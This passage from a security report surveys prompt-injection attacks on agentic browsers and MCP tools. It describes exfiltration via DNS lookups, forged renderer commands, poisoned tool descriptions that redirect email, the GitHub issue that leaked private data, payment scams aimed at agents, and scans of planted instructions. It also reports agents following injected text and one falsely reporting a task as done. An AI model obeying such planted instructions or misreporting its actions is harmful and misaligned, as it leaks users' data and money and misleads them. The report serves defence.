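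The false claim about Gagarin resembles the reflected form, since the user asked the agent to read a document and the document's contents determined the answer. Trail of Bits demonstrated the persistent form with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instructions in the message and sent out the names of contacts or parts of other messages.

In cross-site request forgery, a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. The browser attaches cookies, the small pieces of data that keep the visitor signed in, so the site treats the request as the visitor's own. Trail of Bits carried out a similar attack through an agent, getting it to open a page on a service where the user was signed in, find a name on it and send the name out. An ordinary forged request can make a site do something, but the same-origin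 policy normally prevents the attacker from reading the reply. The attack through an agent is more powerful because the agent reads the reply and can pass it on.

In another test, the agent silently signed the user in to an account that belonged to the attacker. The user might then enter private information, thinking the account was their own.

Blocking the attacker's website did not reliably stop data from leaking. Trail of Bits put data in the names of non-existent addresses under a permitted domain, where anyone who could watch the computer's unencrypted address lookups could read it. It also hid data in unusual web searches that the attacker could monitor. A list of permitted websites therefore has to cover searches and failed requests as well as pages that load.

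### Forged commands from pages and extensions

An attacker who can write to the channel that carries the user's requests does not need to fool the model. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) tested this on two open-source agentic browsers and seven agentic Chrome extensions.

Modern browsers run pages from different websites in separate processes called renderers. If an attacker uses a bug to take over one renderer, this separation is supposed to confine the damage to that renderer's site, unless the attacker has a second bug to escape with. The agents that Lee and colleagues studied run in a more privileged process, which receives the user's request as an internal message. Renderers can also send messages to this process, because the agent needs page contents.

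The researchers took over a renderer through known bugs and sent a message in the format of a user's request. The privileged process passed it to the model without checking who had sent it. The forged requests worked on eight of the nine products, all except WebPilot, which could only read and summarise pages. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference submission site, downloaded the victim's paper and sent its abstract to the attacker.

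With the same foothold, the researchers could also take the stored key to the user's language-model service from seven products and past conversations from five. They then used conversations stored by an extension called Nanobrowser to make the extension write a convincing phishing email and send it from the victim's Gmail account.

This route requires a serious browser bug, and the researchers used an old version of Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome and many agentic browsers are built on. But from 2023 to 2025, by their count, an average of at least one Chrome bug every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches, which makes testing an old version more realistic.

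Unlike prompt injection, forged messages have a conventional fix. The browser already records which site each renderer is displaying, and a hijacked renderer cannot change that record. Lee and colleagues recommend that the agent accept requests only from its own task panel and store its data where renderers cannot access it.

A browser extension can reach the channel without exploiting a renderer bug. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported demonstrations by Forever Security on Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. In these products, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from a trusted page on the vendor's website. An extension with two common permissions, one of which ad blockers use, could insert its own code into that page and send commands as if they came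 from the vendor.

Forever Security used a browser extension to take control of the agent in every product except Chrome, where the extension could instead read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. The attack requires the user to have installed the attacker's extension, and the company did not report any real attacks. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The evidence for the other three flaws comes from Forever Security itself, although it says all five vendors paid it bounties.

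### Scams that work on agents

A dishonest website can present an agent with a fake shop or login page and let the agent carry on with its task. It may not need hidden instructions or a forged message. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, published in May 2026, studies how the tricks that websites play on people affect agents. It treats the agent as a confused deputy that cannot distinguish a step in its task from an attack.

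The researchers began with a model of an agent that looks at a page and then acts, and extended it to cover all the parts of a browser. From this they derived 20 attacks, some from the older web and others specific to language models, and carried out 18. Ten of the threats were web attacks that reappeared, often in a more harmful form, once page content could influence an agent. The researchers then repeated 14 of the 18 attacks on four models from several vendors, and the attacks worked across them. This suggests a weakness in how agents use the web, since a fault in one company's training would be unlikely to affect all four models.

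Dark patterns are page designs that push visitors towards choices they did not intend to make. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* describes 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real websites. The designs steered agents to a bad outcome in more than 70% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so a more capable agent will not necessarily be harder to deceive. However, an unwanted subscription is a much smaller loss than a stolen account.

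The security company LayerX demonstrated an attack that combines a deceptive setting with explicit instructions. Harper's *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* describes a web game, based on the video game *BioShock*, that a user asks an agent to play. The game first rewards a wrong answer to simple arithmetic, which establishes that normal rules do not apply. Later steps lead the agent to a GitHub page and get it to hand over the user's credentials. The attack worked on six products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's Chrome extension, and only OpenAI had fixed the problem when Harper wrote. The attacker's instructions are hard to reject as foreign to the task because the user has asked the agent to follow the game's rules.

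### The cost of keeping an agent on one site

Many of the tasks people want from an agent involve more than one site, such as comparing prices at two shops or copying an address from an email into a delivery form. According to the University of Washington, Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study and also the most limited.

Trail of Bits proposes an extended same-origin policy strict enough to prevent some ordinary tasks. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the conversation. With no sites on the list, the agent could make requests freely. With one, it could make requests only to that site. With two or more, it could make none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model's next action. An agent that had read two hotels' websites could tell the user which room was cheaper, but could not book it. An agent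 could search the web only before it had read any other site. As a simpler short-term measure, Trail of Bits suggests running an agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, but the agent could then use the user's accounts only if the user signed in again.

A less restrictive design lets data move between sites when the user agrees. Google limits Chrome's agent to sites related to its task, while Wang and colleagues track the data. Their system, SOPGuard, labels whatever the agent reads with the site it came from and keeps the label when the model rewrites the text. If the agent is about to write labelled data into a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In their tests on BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero, added 2% to 6% to running time and made no statistically significant difference to how well the agent completed ordinary tasks.

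The zero means that SOPGuard interrupted every forbidden transfer in the test, but in practice the user still has to refuse the bad ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research in which people overlooked warnings and grew careless when they saw too many. An agent that regularly moves details between email, calendars and booking sites would produce many confirmation requests. These would probably protect users better if they were rare, but that depends on keeping most tasks within one site or letting users approve certain transfers in advance.

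Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised people to avoid agentic browsers for now, but their later guidance for users recommends only caution, with particular care around Claude in Chrome because it can run JavaScript on any page. Even strict separation between sites would not have prevented the theft from Instagram, because the attacker's message and the user's private messages were on the same site. Trail of Bits notes that an agent able to write there could send the stolen data through Instagram's own chat.

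## What attackers have planted on the open web

Zenity, Trail of Bits and the university researchers wrote their own attack texts, so their results do not show how often other people plant such texts. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) for instructions that others had planted. They confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000. None of the paper's researchers lists a security company as an employer.

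### Searching 1.2 billion pages

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made up about half of its October 2025 collection. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches when they searched every page for them. More than half were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand, counting only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine. The exception was HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, where they counted every match.

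The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue servers on the internet. This brought the collection to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The additions are useful for studying what people plant but not for estimating how common planted instructions are, because they retrieved only responses that contained one of their phrases.

The count is a minimum. The search could miss instructions that are in other languages, in images, on pages that require a login, or shown only to AI agents. It could also miss subtler wording, such as the claim in Zenity's invitation to Comet that a button was broken. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the 15,387 instructions tried to replace the agent's task outright, but a search built around typical injection phrases would mostly find instructions of that kind.

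Of the 12,075 instructions from Common Crawl, 81% came from the website's own operator. Another 18% were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and other posts by users. However, Common Crawl contains little social media, and the comment Zenity used to attack Atlas was on X. Of the 8,620 pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

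### Pranks, promotion and resistance to scrapers

The researchers sorted all 15,387 instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output | 8,469 | 1,840 | Produce random numbers |
| Restrict use of the content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Leave a person's details out of any answer |
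| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given word when filling in a form |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Write something unrelated |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Give a business only good reviews |
| Run commands | 157 | 24 | Delete a database or all files |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues classify the requests for nonsense as offensive. But based on their counts, at least 1,593 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both a request for nonsense and an instruction restricting the use of content. Many of these sites' owners were probably trying to disrupt scrapers, programs that copy websites' content automatically. The 13 attempts to steal information made up less than 0.1% of the collection, and nine of them asked only for the system prompt.

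Google, which makes a browser agent and defences for it, described a similar mixture in April 2026. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl for typical phrases, then Gemini classified the matches and people checked the results. They found jokes that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add context to summaries, and businesses promoting themselves over competitors. One site tried to deter agents by sending them to a page that never finished loading. Attempts at theft were few and simple, and the example Google published was a website owner's experiment. Google also found commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but thought them unlikely to work. It published no counts for these categories.

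Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells a defence, gave a more alarming account in March 2026. Its research team, Unit 42, put data destruction at 14.2% of the aims it found and unauthorised transactions at 6.2%, with irrelevant output the largest category at 28.6%. The company does not give the number of cases behind these percentages. It collected them through its own monitoring, which may pick up more malicious websites than a general crawl does. It also rates severity by the action an instruction describes, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent that reads the page has a database. Google's reading, that most such lines are experiments or pranks, seems closer to the truth, although an agent with access to a command line could still do real damage by obeying one.

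Unit 42 also found an apparently serious attack. A page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments, contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement. The attacker made some of the text transparent or shrank it to nothing, repeated the request in several languages, and used a script to assemble other copies after the page loaded. If a filter caught one version, another might still reach the model. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in actual use.

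### Pages that ask agents for money

In several of Unit 42's other cases, attackers tried to get agents to spend money. One page contained instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and others had instructions to make a donation, buy a subscription or order running shoes. The requests are crude, and a user who had asked for a summary would have no reason to want any of them.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a page that made the payment look like part of the user's task. Zscaler also sells a defence. The page posed as documentation for a Python software library and was full of search terms, so that an agent trying to fix an installation problem might find it. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker claimed that a missing licence key had caused the error and that a $3 developer licence would fix it. The attacker repeated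 this in the page's structured data, which is meant for search engines and which some agents may trust more than ordinary page text. The attack resembles the intent collision in Zenity's tests, because buying a licence is sometimes a real step in a programming job.

Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. According to SC Media, other sites contained requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. Zscaler and Unit 42 both list the running-shoe site.

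Zscaler tested the $3 page on an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 language models tested. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so four in 26 is the share of models that paid, not the attack's success rate.

A second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to rank the fake site first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site, one model accepted the fake when it saw it alongside other web sources, and a different model did when it saw the fake alone. An agent is therefore less likely to fall for this sort of fraud if it checks the address against a known good one.

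### Signs of growth

Google repeated its scan on several monthly Common Crawl archives and found a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Each archive holds two to three billion pages, but Google does not say how many malicious cases it found, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also does not collect exactly the same pages every month, which could account for some of the change.

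Forcepoint, another security vendor, published ten examples in the same month as Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys among their aims. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought shared wording across several domains pointed to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of shared wording, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their 15,387 instructions. But one of the most common templates, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages and only two hosts, so a couple of operators had probably repeated it across their own sites.

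A newer scan by Signals Corps covered 217 million server responses from a 2026 Common Crawl archive and found nearly 8,000 sites that sent headers addressed to AI systems, according to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. That figure can't be compared with the 285 hosts in the earlier crawl, because Signals Corps counted every header addressed to AI, and only some of those headers tried to manipulate it. One of the more striking examples, which urged agents to run a command, came from a research project's decoy site for studying agents.

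The most recent count is from GitHub, where developers report problems (issues) and propose changes to software (pull requests). In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), who work for the security company Radware, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI, or 16 per million items. They compare this with about 13 per million web pages, but that figure appears to combine the Censys and Shodan findings with the number of pages in Common Crawl. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 instructions per million pages.

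Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in every 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents. The rate of hidden text in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million between June and September 2026. But the projects' own notes grew fivefold in that time, so the increase is poor evidence that attacks are spreading.

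The attacks were more carefully aimed than most on the web. Over half targeted agents that a project's maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run automated checks, and about one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. One attack, in an apparently ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, told the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it. The Cline incident, described later, also began with a GitHub issue.

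### From a planted instruction to a successful attack

A scan of the web can establish only that the page with the $3 licence scam exists. For the scam to work, an agent has to find the page, and the software around the model has to pass the hidden text to the model. The model then has to treat the purchase as part of its task. The agent also needs a way to pay, and the payment has to go through without the user stopping it.

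About half of the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in HTTP headers, which an agent that reads only a page's visible text or a screenshot would never receive.

The researchers also tested whether models follow the instructions that reach them. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML code. Plain text removes the signs that something was hidden, so the instruction looks like the rest of the page. The smallest models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

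We can't infer much from these rates about a carefully targeted attack. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models had no tools, so following one might only mean writing the summary in German. But some models failed on long pages before they could answer, which made them look more resistant than they were.

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks on five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after they removed the hidden comments. Removing text that people cannot see is an easy defence, and GitHub projects have little reason not to use it. It would help less on the wider web, where Unit 42 classed 37.8% of the delivery methods it found as visible text. Unit 42 again did not give the number of cases.

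### The evidence of losses

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns that Zscaler found. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated, and Zscaler's account does not support the claim. Zscaler describes an agent making payments only in its own test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suggests the money may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person, because the page offered the same licence to human visitors.

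TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, from October 2026, describes the closest thing to a real victim. Forever Security, the company behind the browser-extension attacks described earlier, says it found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user signed in. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file arrived, but assumes a website put it in the downloads folder. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the case.

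None of these sources documents a person or company that lost money or data to an instruction on a web page, but successful attacks could have gone unnoticed. A $3 charge for a developer licence looks like an ordinary purchase, and the agent may report that it has finished the job, as Comet did after emptying the password vault in Zenity's test. If an attacker uses a stolen password weeks later, the victim has little reason to connect it with a page an agent read. The user and the company running the agent hold most of the records that could link the two, and researchers who scan the web cannot see those records.

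Still, few attacks probably succeeded unnoticed on the part of the web that these scans covered, because few of the instructions attempted theft and models rarely followed them. The scans are much less reassuring about email and calendar invitations, because those never enter a public archive and an attacker can write each one for a particular victim.

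## Poisoned tool descriptions and tool results

An agent reads a tool's description before deciding whether to use the tool, whereas a web page can influence it only after it opens the page. An attacker who writes the description can therefore give the agent instructions before it makes any calls. Attackers can also put instructions in material that a legitimate tool fetches, such as a bug report. The model reads both descriptions and results as text in its context, but most defences against poisoned descriptions don't stop malicious instructions in results.

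### How MCP presents a tool

MCP connects clients to servers. A client is part of the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server offers tools and may run on the user's own computer or on someone else's. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the parameters the tool accepts. The entry for a weather tool, for example, would describe what the tool reports and include a city parameter with its own short description.

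The client usually adds these entries to the model's context, next to the user's request. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters, the client sends the call to the server and adds the result to the context too. Clients should also pass on error messages to help the model correct its mistakes, so even a failed call can bring in text from the server.

Some clients load full tool schemas only when the agent needs them, so a poisoned schema has fewer chances to affect unrelated tasks. One example is agent-browser, a program that lets agents operate a browser.

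Tools can also carry annotations, which are optional notes on how they behave. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, a rule already in the June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The tools specification has no equally explicit warning about descriptions, although the model reads those too. It recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see, ask for confirmation, and display a call's inputs before sending them. According to its documentation, MCP cannot enforce these recommendations.

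This version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the project plans to release the next on 30 March 2027. Akamai, a security vendor, says the July version removed older weaknesses in sessions and authentication. Those changes don't stop tool poisoning, because a poisoned description can arrive over a properly authenticated connection.

### A calculator that redirected email

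In April 2025 Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, demonstrated tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a tool's name, description or parameters. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two tests on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In both, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers.

In the first test, the tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files before using the tool. One contained Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other contained the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The instructions also directed the model to put the files' contents in an extra parameter, presented as a note, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

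When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read the files and asked for approval to call the tool. The approval window showed the tool's name but hid most of the input, including the key. By approving what looked like a calculation, the user could unknowingly send the files to the attacker's server.

For the second test, Invariant also connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The calculator's description now contained a false rule about the email tool: every message had to go to one particular address to avoid a technical fault, and the software would find the real recipient in the body. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, Cursor called the trusted tool with the attacker's address as the recipient.

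The attacker did not need Cursor to call the calculator. Both tools' descriptions were in the context when the model filled in the recipient, and nothing stopped the calculator's description from influencing how the model used the email tool. Invariant calls this shadowing. The email tool's code was unchanged, and it received a correctly formed request from a client with permission to send mail. The session log mentioned only the trusted email tool, so the user would have noticed the wrong address only by checking the call's inputs.

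This is outcome manipulation rather than control-flow hijacking, because the user did ask for an email and the attacker changed only the recipient.

Invariant gave no success rates and reported no victims. It claimed that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier were also vulnerable, but it published results only for Cursor. The tests are good evidence that the attack is possible, but they do not show how often a 2026 model would follow a poisoned tool description.

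The security vendor Island later scanned 33,563 published builds of MCP servers and found a tool description with instructions to keep a log hidden from the user. Island points out that the instructions mattered only if an application offered the tool, the agent called it and the model obeyed. Invariant's email test shows that some poisoned descriptions can work even if the agent never calls the tool they describe.

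### Descriptions that change after approval

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools when they first connect to it. The server can later change a tool's description, which Invariant calls a rug pull. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) summarises another Invariant demonstration, in which the user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server to the same client. The malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

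The July 2026 specification lets a server's list of tools change over time, but not as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A server that counted its uses and then changed its description would seem to break this rule, but an attacker has no reason to obey it. Servers that support change notices should tell clients when the list changes, but clients do not have to ask the user to approve the tools again. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without anyone's approval.

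A server can also pass to a new owner. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), by a researcher at the vendor Ox Security, describes a survey of 15,465 listed MCP servers on 5,095 distinct hosts. Six of the hosts, a very small share, used expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. Ox did not report that anyone had exploited these domains.

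### A public issue and private repositories

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool that worked as intended. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers created a test account with several private repositories (project stores) and a public one for a Pac-Man game.

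Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository, so the attacker needed no special access. The researchers opened one complaining that the game's author was not widely known and asking for more information about them. The user then asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues. GitHub's server returned the text of the issue, as it should have.

The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read the user's private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request on the Pac-Man project. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

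The agent had three permissions, and there was a good reason for each of them:

- It could read issues in the public repository, because a maintainer needs to know about reported bugs.
- It could read private repositories, because the user might want help with private code.
- It could open pull requests, because the user might want it to propose a fix.

The first permission exposed the agent to the attacker's text, the second gave it access to private data, and the third let it publish that data. Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one MCP server met all three of his conditions for data theft.

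That combination seems to be common. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that Noma Security, another vendor, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and other agent add-ons. Noma found that half of the servers that could communicate externally also handled untrusted input and had access to sensitive data.

Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many people choose to allow all calls and stop watching. A user who did watch would see the agent read an issue, read some files and open a pull request, which are all normal steps in programming. To catch the attack, the user would have to notice that the pull request contained private information.

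The NSA's summary misleadingly attributes this leak to "malicious or compromised tools". Invariant stresses that the tools were trustworthy and that GitHub could not fix the problem through changes to its server alone. A company that blamed the tools might inspect GitHub's server, find nothing wrong and remain exposed. The NSA's criticism that users gave the server broad access to all their repositories is better founded.

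### Both routes in Chrome's WebMCP

WebMCP lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. A booking site could provide a tool for choosing dates, for example, so the agent doesn't have to click through a calendar. Chrome offers WebMCP from version 149 as an origin trial, an experiment that websites can join (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The agent may be signed in to the user's accounts when it encounters a site's tools.

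In its June guidance for agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns of two routes of attack. Malicious manifests are tool definitions with instructions hidden in their names, descriptions or parameters, as in Invariant's calculator example. Contaminated outputs are results from an otherwise trustworthy site that contain a stranger's instructions, perhaps in a user's comment, as with the GitHub issue. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft slide deck (Huang, 2025), had already described both routes.

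Chrome recommends limiting an agent to sites relevant to its task and confirming actions with the user. It also recommends a critic, a second model that compares the planned call with the user's request, usually without access to the untrusted content. A critic could help against both poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned results. In Invariant's email test, the comparison would have shown that the agent chose a different recipient from the one the user named.

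The guidance also recommends spotlighting, in which developers put markers around untrusted text or convert it to Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoding stops an attacker from forging the marker that ends the untrusted section, but it makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode and read the text, so it may follow any instructions in it. In tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, adaptive attacks nearly always defeated a version of spotlighting.

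In a companion guide for websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) asks developers to label three kinds of tools: those that return content from outsiders, those that take actions with serious consequences, such as transferring money, and those that only read data. A site can use the first label to warn an agent about its users' comments, for example. But because sites label their own tools, a dishonest site can leave that label off or mark a tool that changes an account as read-only.

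In its advice on confirmations, Chrome says an agent should assume that a tool changes something unless the tool's description or annotations clearly state otherwise. If an agent followed this literally, an attacker could switch off the confirmation by writing a description that says the tool changes nothing. It is safer to follow MCP's rule and treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted.

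### Poisoned servers and malicious skills

Ox Security scanned 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, and code that runs as soon as someone installs or imports the software in 16%. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection and tool poisoning, 0% ran code on installation or import, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

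These percentages describe only the servers and skills that Ox flagged. About 22 of every 100 flagged servers had the problem. The published figures do not include the total number flagged, so they cannot be used to estimate how common poisoned tools are. They suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of the components that worried Ox.

Real attacks through skills are better documented. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a marketplace for its skills. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. The attackers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old to publish on ClawHub.

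Most of these attacks relied on tricking the user rather than hijacking an agent. The professional-looking pages for 335 of the skills included instructions to install false prerequisites, which put password-stealing malware on the user's computer. A few other skills hid a backdoor in working code or stole the assistant's credentials.

Snyk, which also sells security software, found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of its sample. That figure includes careless mistakes, such as leaving a password in the code, so it is not an estimate of how many skills are attacks. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which is about 2% of the skills if each payload was in a different one. Koi's figure of 12% may be higher because the two companies counted different things at different times.

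TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a later campaign that Zenity Labs found. Attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, but a download does not show that the malicious version ran or stole anything.

### What each defence can stop

Most of the defences that security companies and agencies recommend protect against malicious tools. Only a few help when a legitimate tool returns instructions written by a third party.

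| Defence | Poisoned from the start | Changed after approval | Hostile content in an honest tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning versions | No | Yes, if the client checks the description as well as the code | No |
| Showing full descriptions | If the user reads and understands them | If the client shows the new text | No |
| Signing | No | Only changes made by someone other than the signer | No |
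| Vetting registries | If reviewers spot the problem | If reviewers check again | No |
| Splitting tools by task | Protects tools used for other tasks | Protects tools used for other tasks | Stops leaks that need a missing tool |
| Limiting text length | Leaves less room for instructions | Leaves less room for instructions | Leaves less room for instructions |
| Limiting access tokens | Reduces the possible damage | Reduces the possible damage | Reduces the possible damage |

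#### Pinning

A client pins a tool by accepting only the version the user approved. Invariant recommends checking the description's hash, a short code that changes if the text does. This check would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of Ox's cases were malicious in the first version Ox observed, so there was no clean version to pin.

Pinning also fails if developers configure a client to fetch the latest version each time it starts, as Help Net Security reports some do with MCP servers. If the server runs on its publisher's computers, as 67% of servers did in Ox's analysis, the client can pin the description but not the code behind it. The vendor AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that a malicious replacement for a trusted plugin could bypass pinning in four leading coding agents. Pinning is still worthwhile because it stops a simple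 attack with little burden on the user.

#### Showing descriptions and inputs

Users would probably get more protection from seeing the important inputs just before a call than from reading tool descriptions. An approval window that displayed the recipient would have revealed the redirected email, and one that displayed the whole note would have revealed the SSH key. A person who read the whole description of Invariant's calculator would probably have become suspicious, but few people will read every tool's description, and Noma found that a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents.

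#### Signing

A digital signature lets a client check who published a tool and whether anyone else has altered it, but the publisher can still sign a poisoned description. Signing would not have stopped the attack with Invariant's calculator, because the attacker created the tool. It would help against an impostor or someone who alters a message in transit. Without signatures, MCP clients have little evidence of where a tool came from. Model Context Protocol's official Python library includes a warning to developers not to use a server's stated identity for security, because that identity is self-reported and unverified.

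SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* notes that npm adopted its current signatures only in 2022, about 12 years after its launch, and argues that agent tools still lack such basic controls. Microsoft's draft design, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), combines signed messages with detection of changed tool definitions. Using both makes sense because a signature alone would not reveal a harmful change by the tool's own publisher.

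#### Vetting

Registries vary widely in what they check. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. GitHub's managed registry blocked it, so review can stop at least some attacks before they reach users.

Reviewers can also miss attacks by looking in the wrong place. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes a real malicious entry in the official MCP Registry, which the company links to the Shai-Hulud software worm. The entry linked to a clean Python package and a GitHub repository that contained malicious material. OX also warns that a server running on its publisher's computers may not use the code in its public repository.

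Scanners have to check instructions as well as code. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a scanner that combines fixed rules with language-model judges. An attacker might try to manipulate these models too, but the approach suits written instructions better than a scan for known malware does. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that AIR got a fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and that the skill reached 26,000 agents. The skill was harmless, so the test is weaker evidence that those scanners would miss a harmful one.

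Even perfect vetting would not have prevented the GitHub leak. A reviewer would have approved GitHub's server, and the attacker wrote the issue later.

#### Shorter text and narrower access

"Limiting tokens" can mean two things. Chrome uses the term to mean limiting the length of text that a model reads, and advises agents to reject a tool's output if it is too long. Its guide for websites recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for an output. The poisoned description in Invariant's email test had about 600 characters, but much of it was meant to make the false rule sound urgent, so an attacker could easily shorten it.

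A stricter format can help more than a length limit when a tool returns simple data. MCP lets a server publish a schema for its results, and clients should check results against it. If a weather tool's temperature field accepts only a number, an attacker cannot put a sentence there. A GitHub issue has to contain free text, so a schema would not have helped in Invariant's demonstration.

An access token is a credential that lets a program use an account. If the user had given GitHub's server a token for only the Pac-Man repository, the agent could not have read the private projects. But it might still have followed the attacker's instructions and made an unwanted change to the game.

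#### Splitting tools by task

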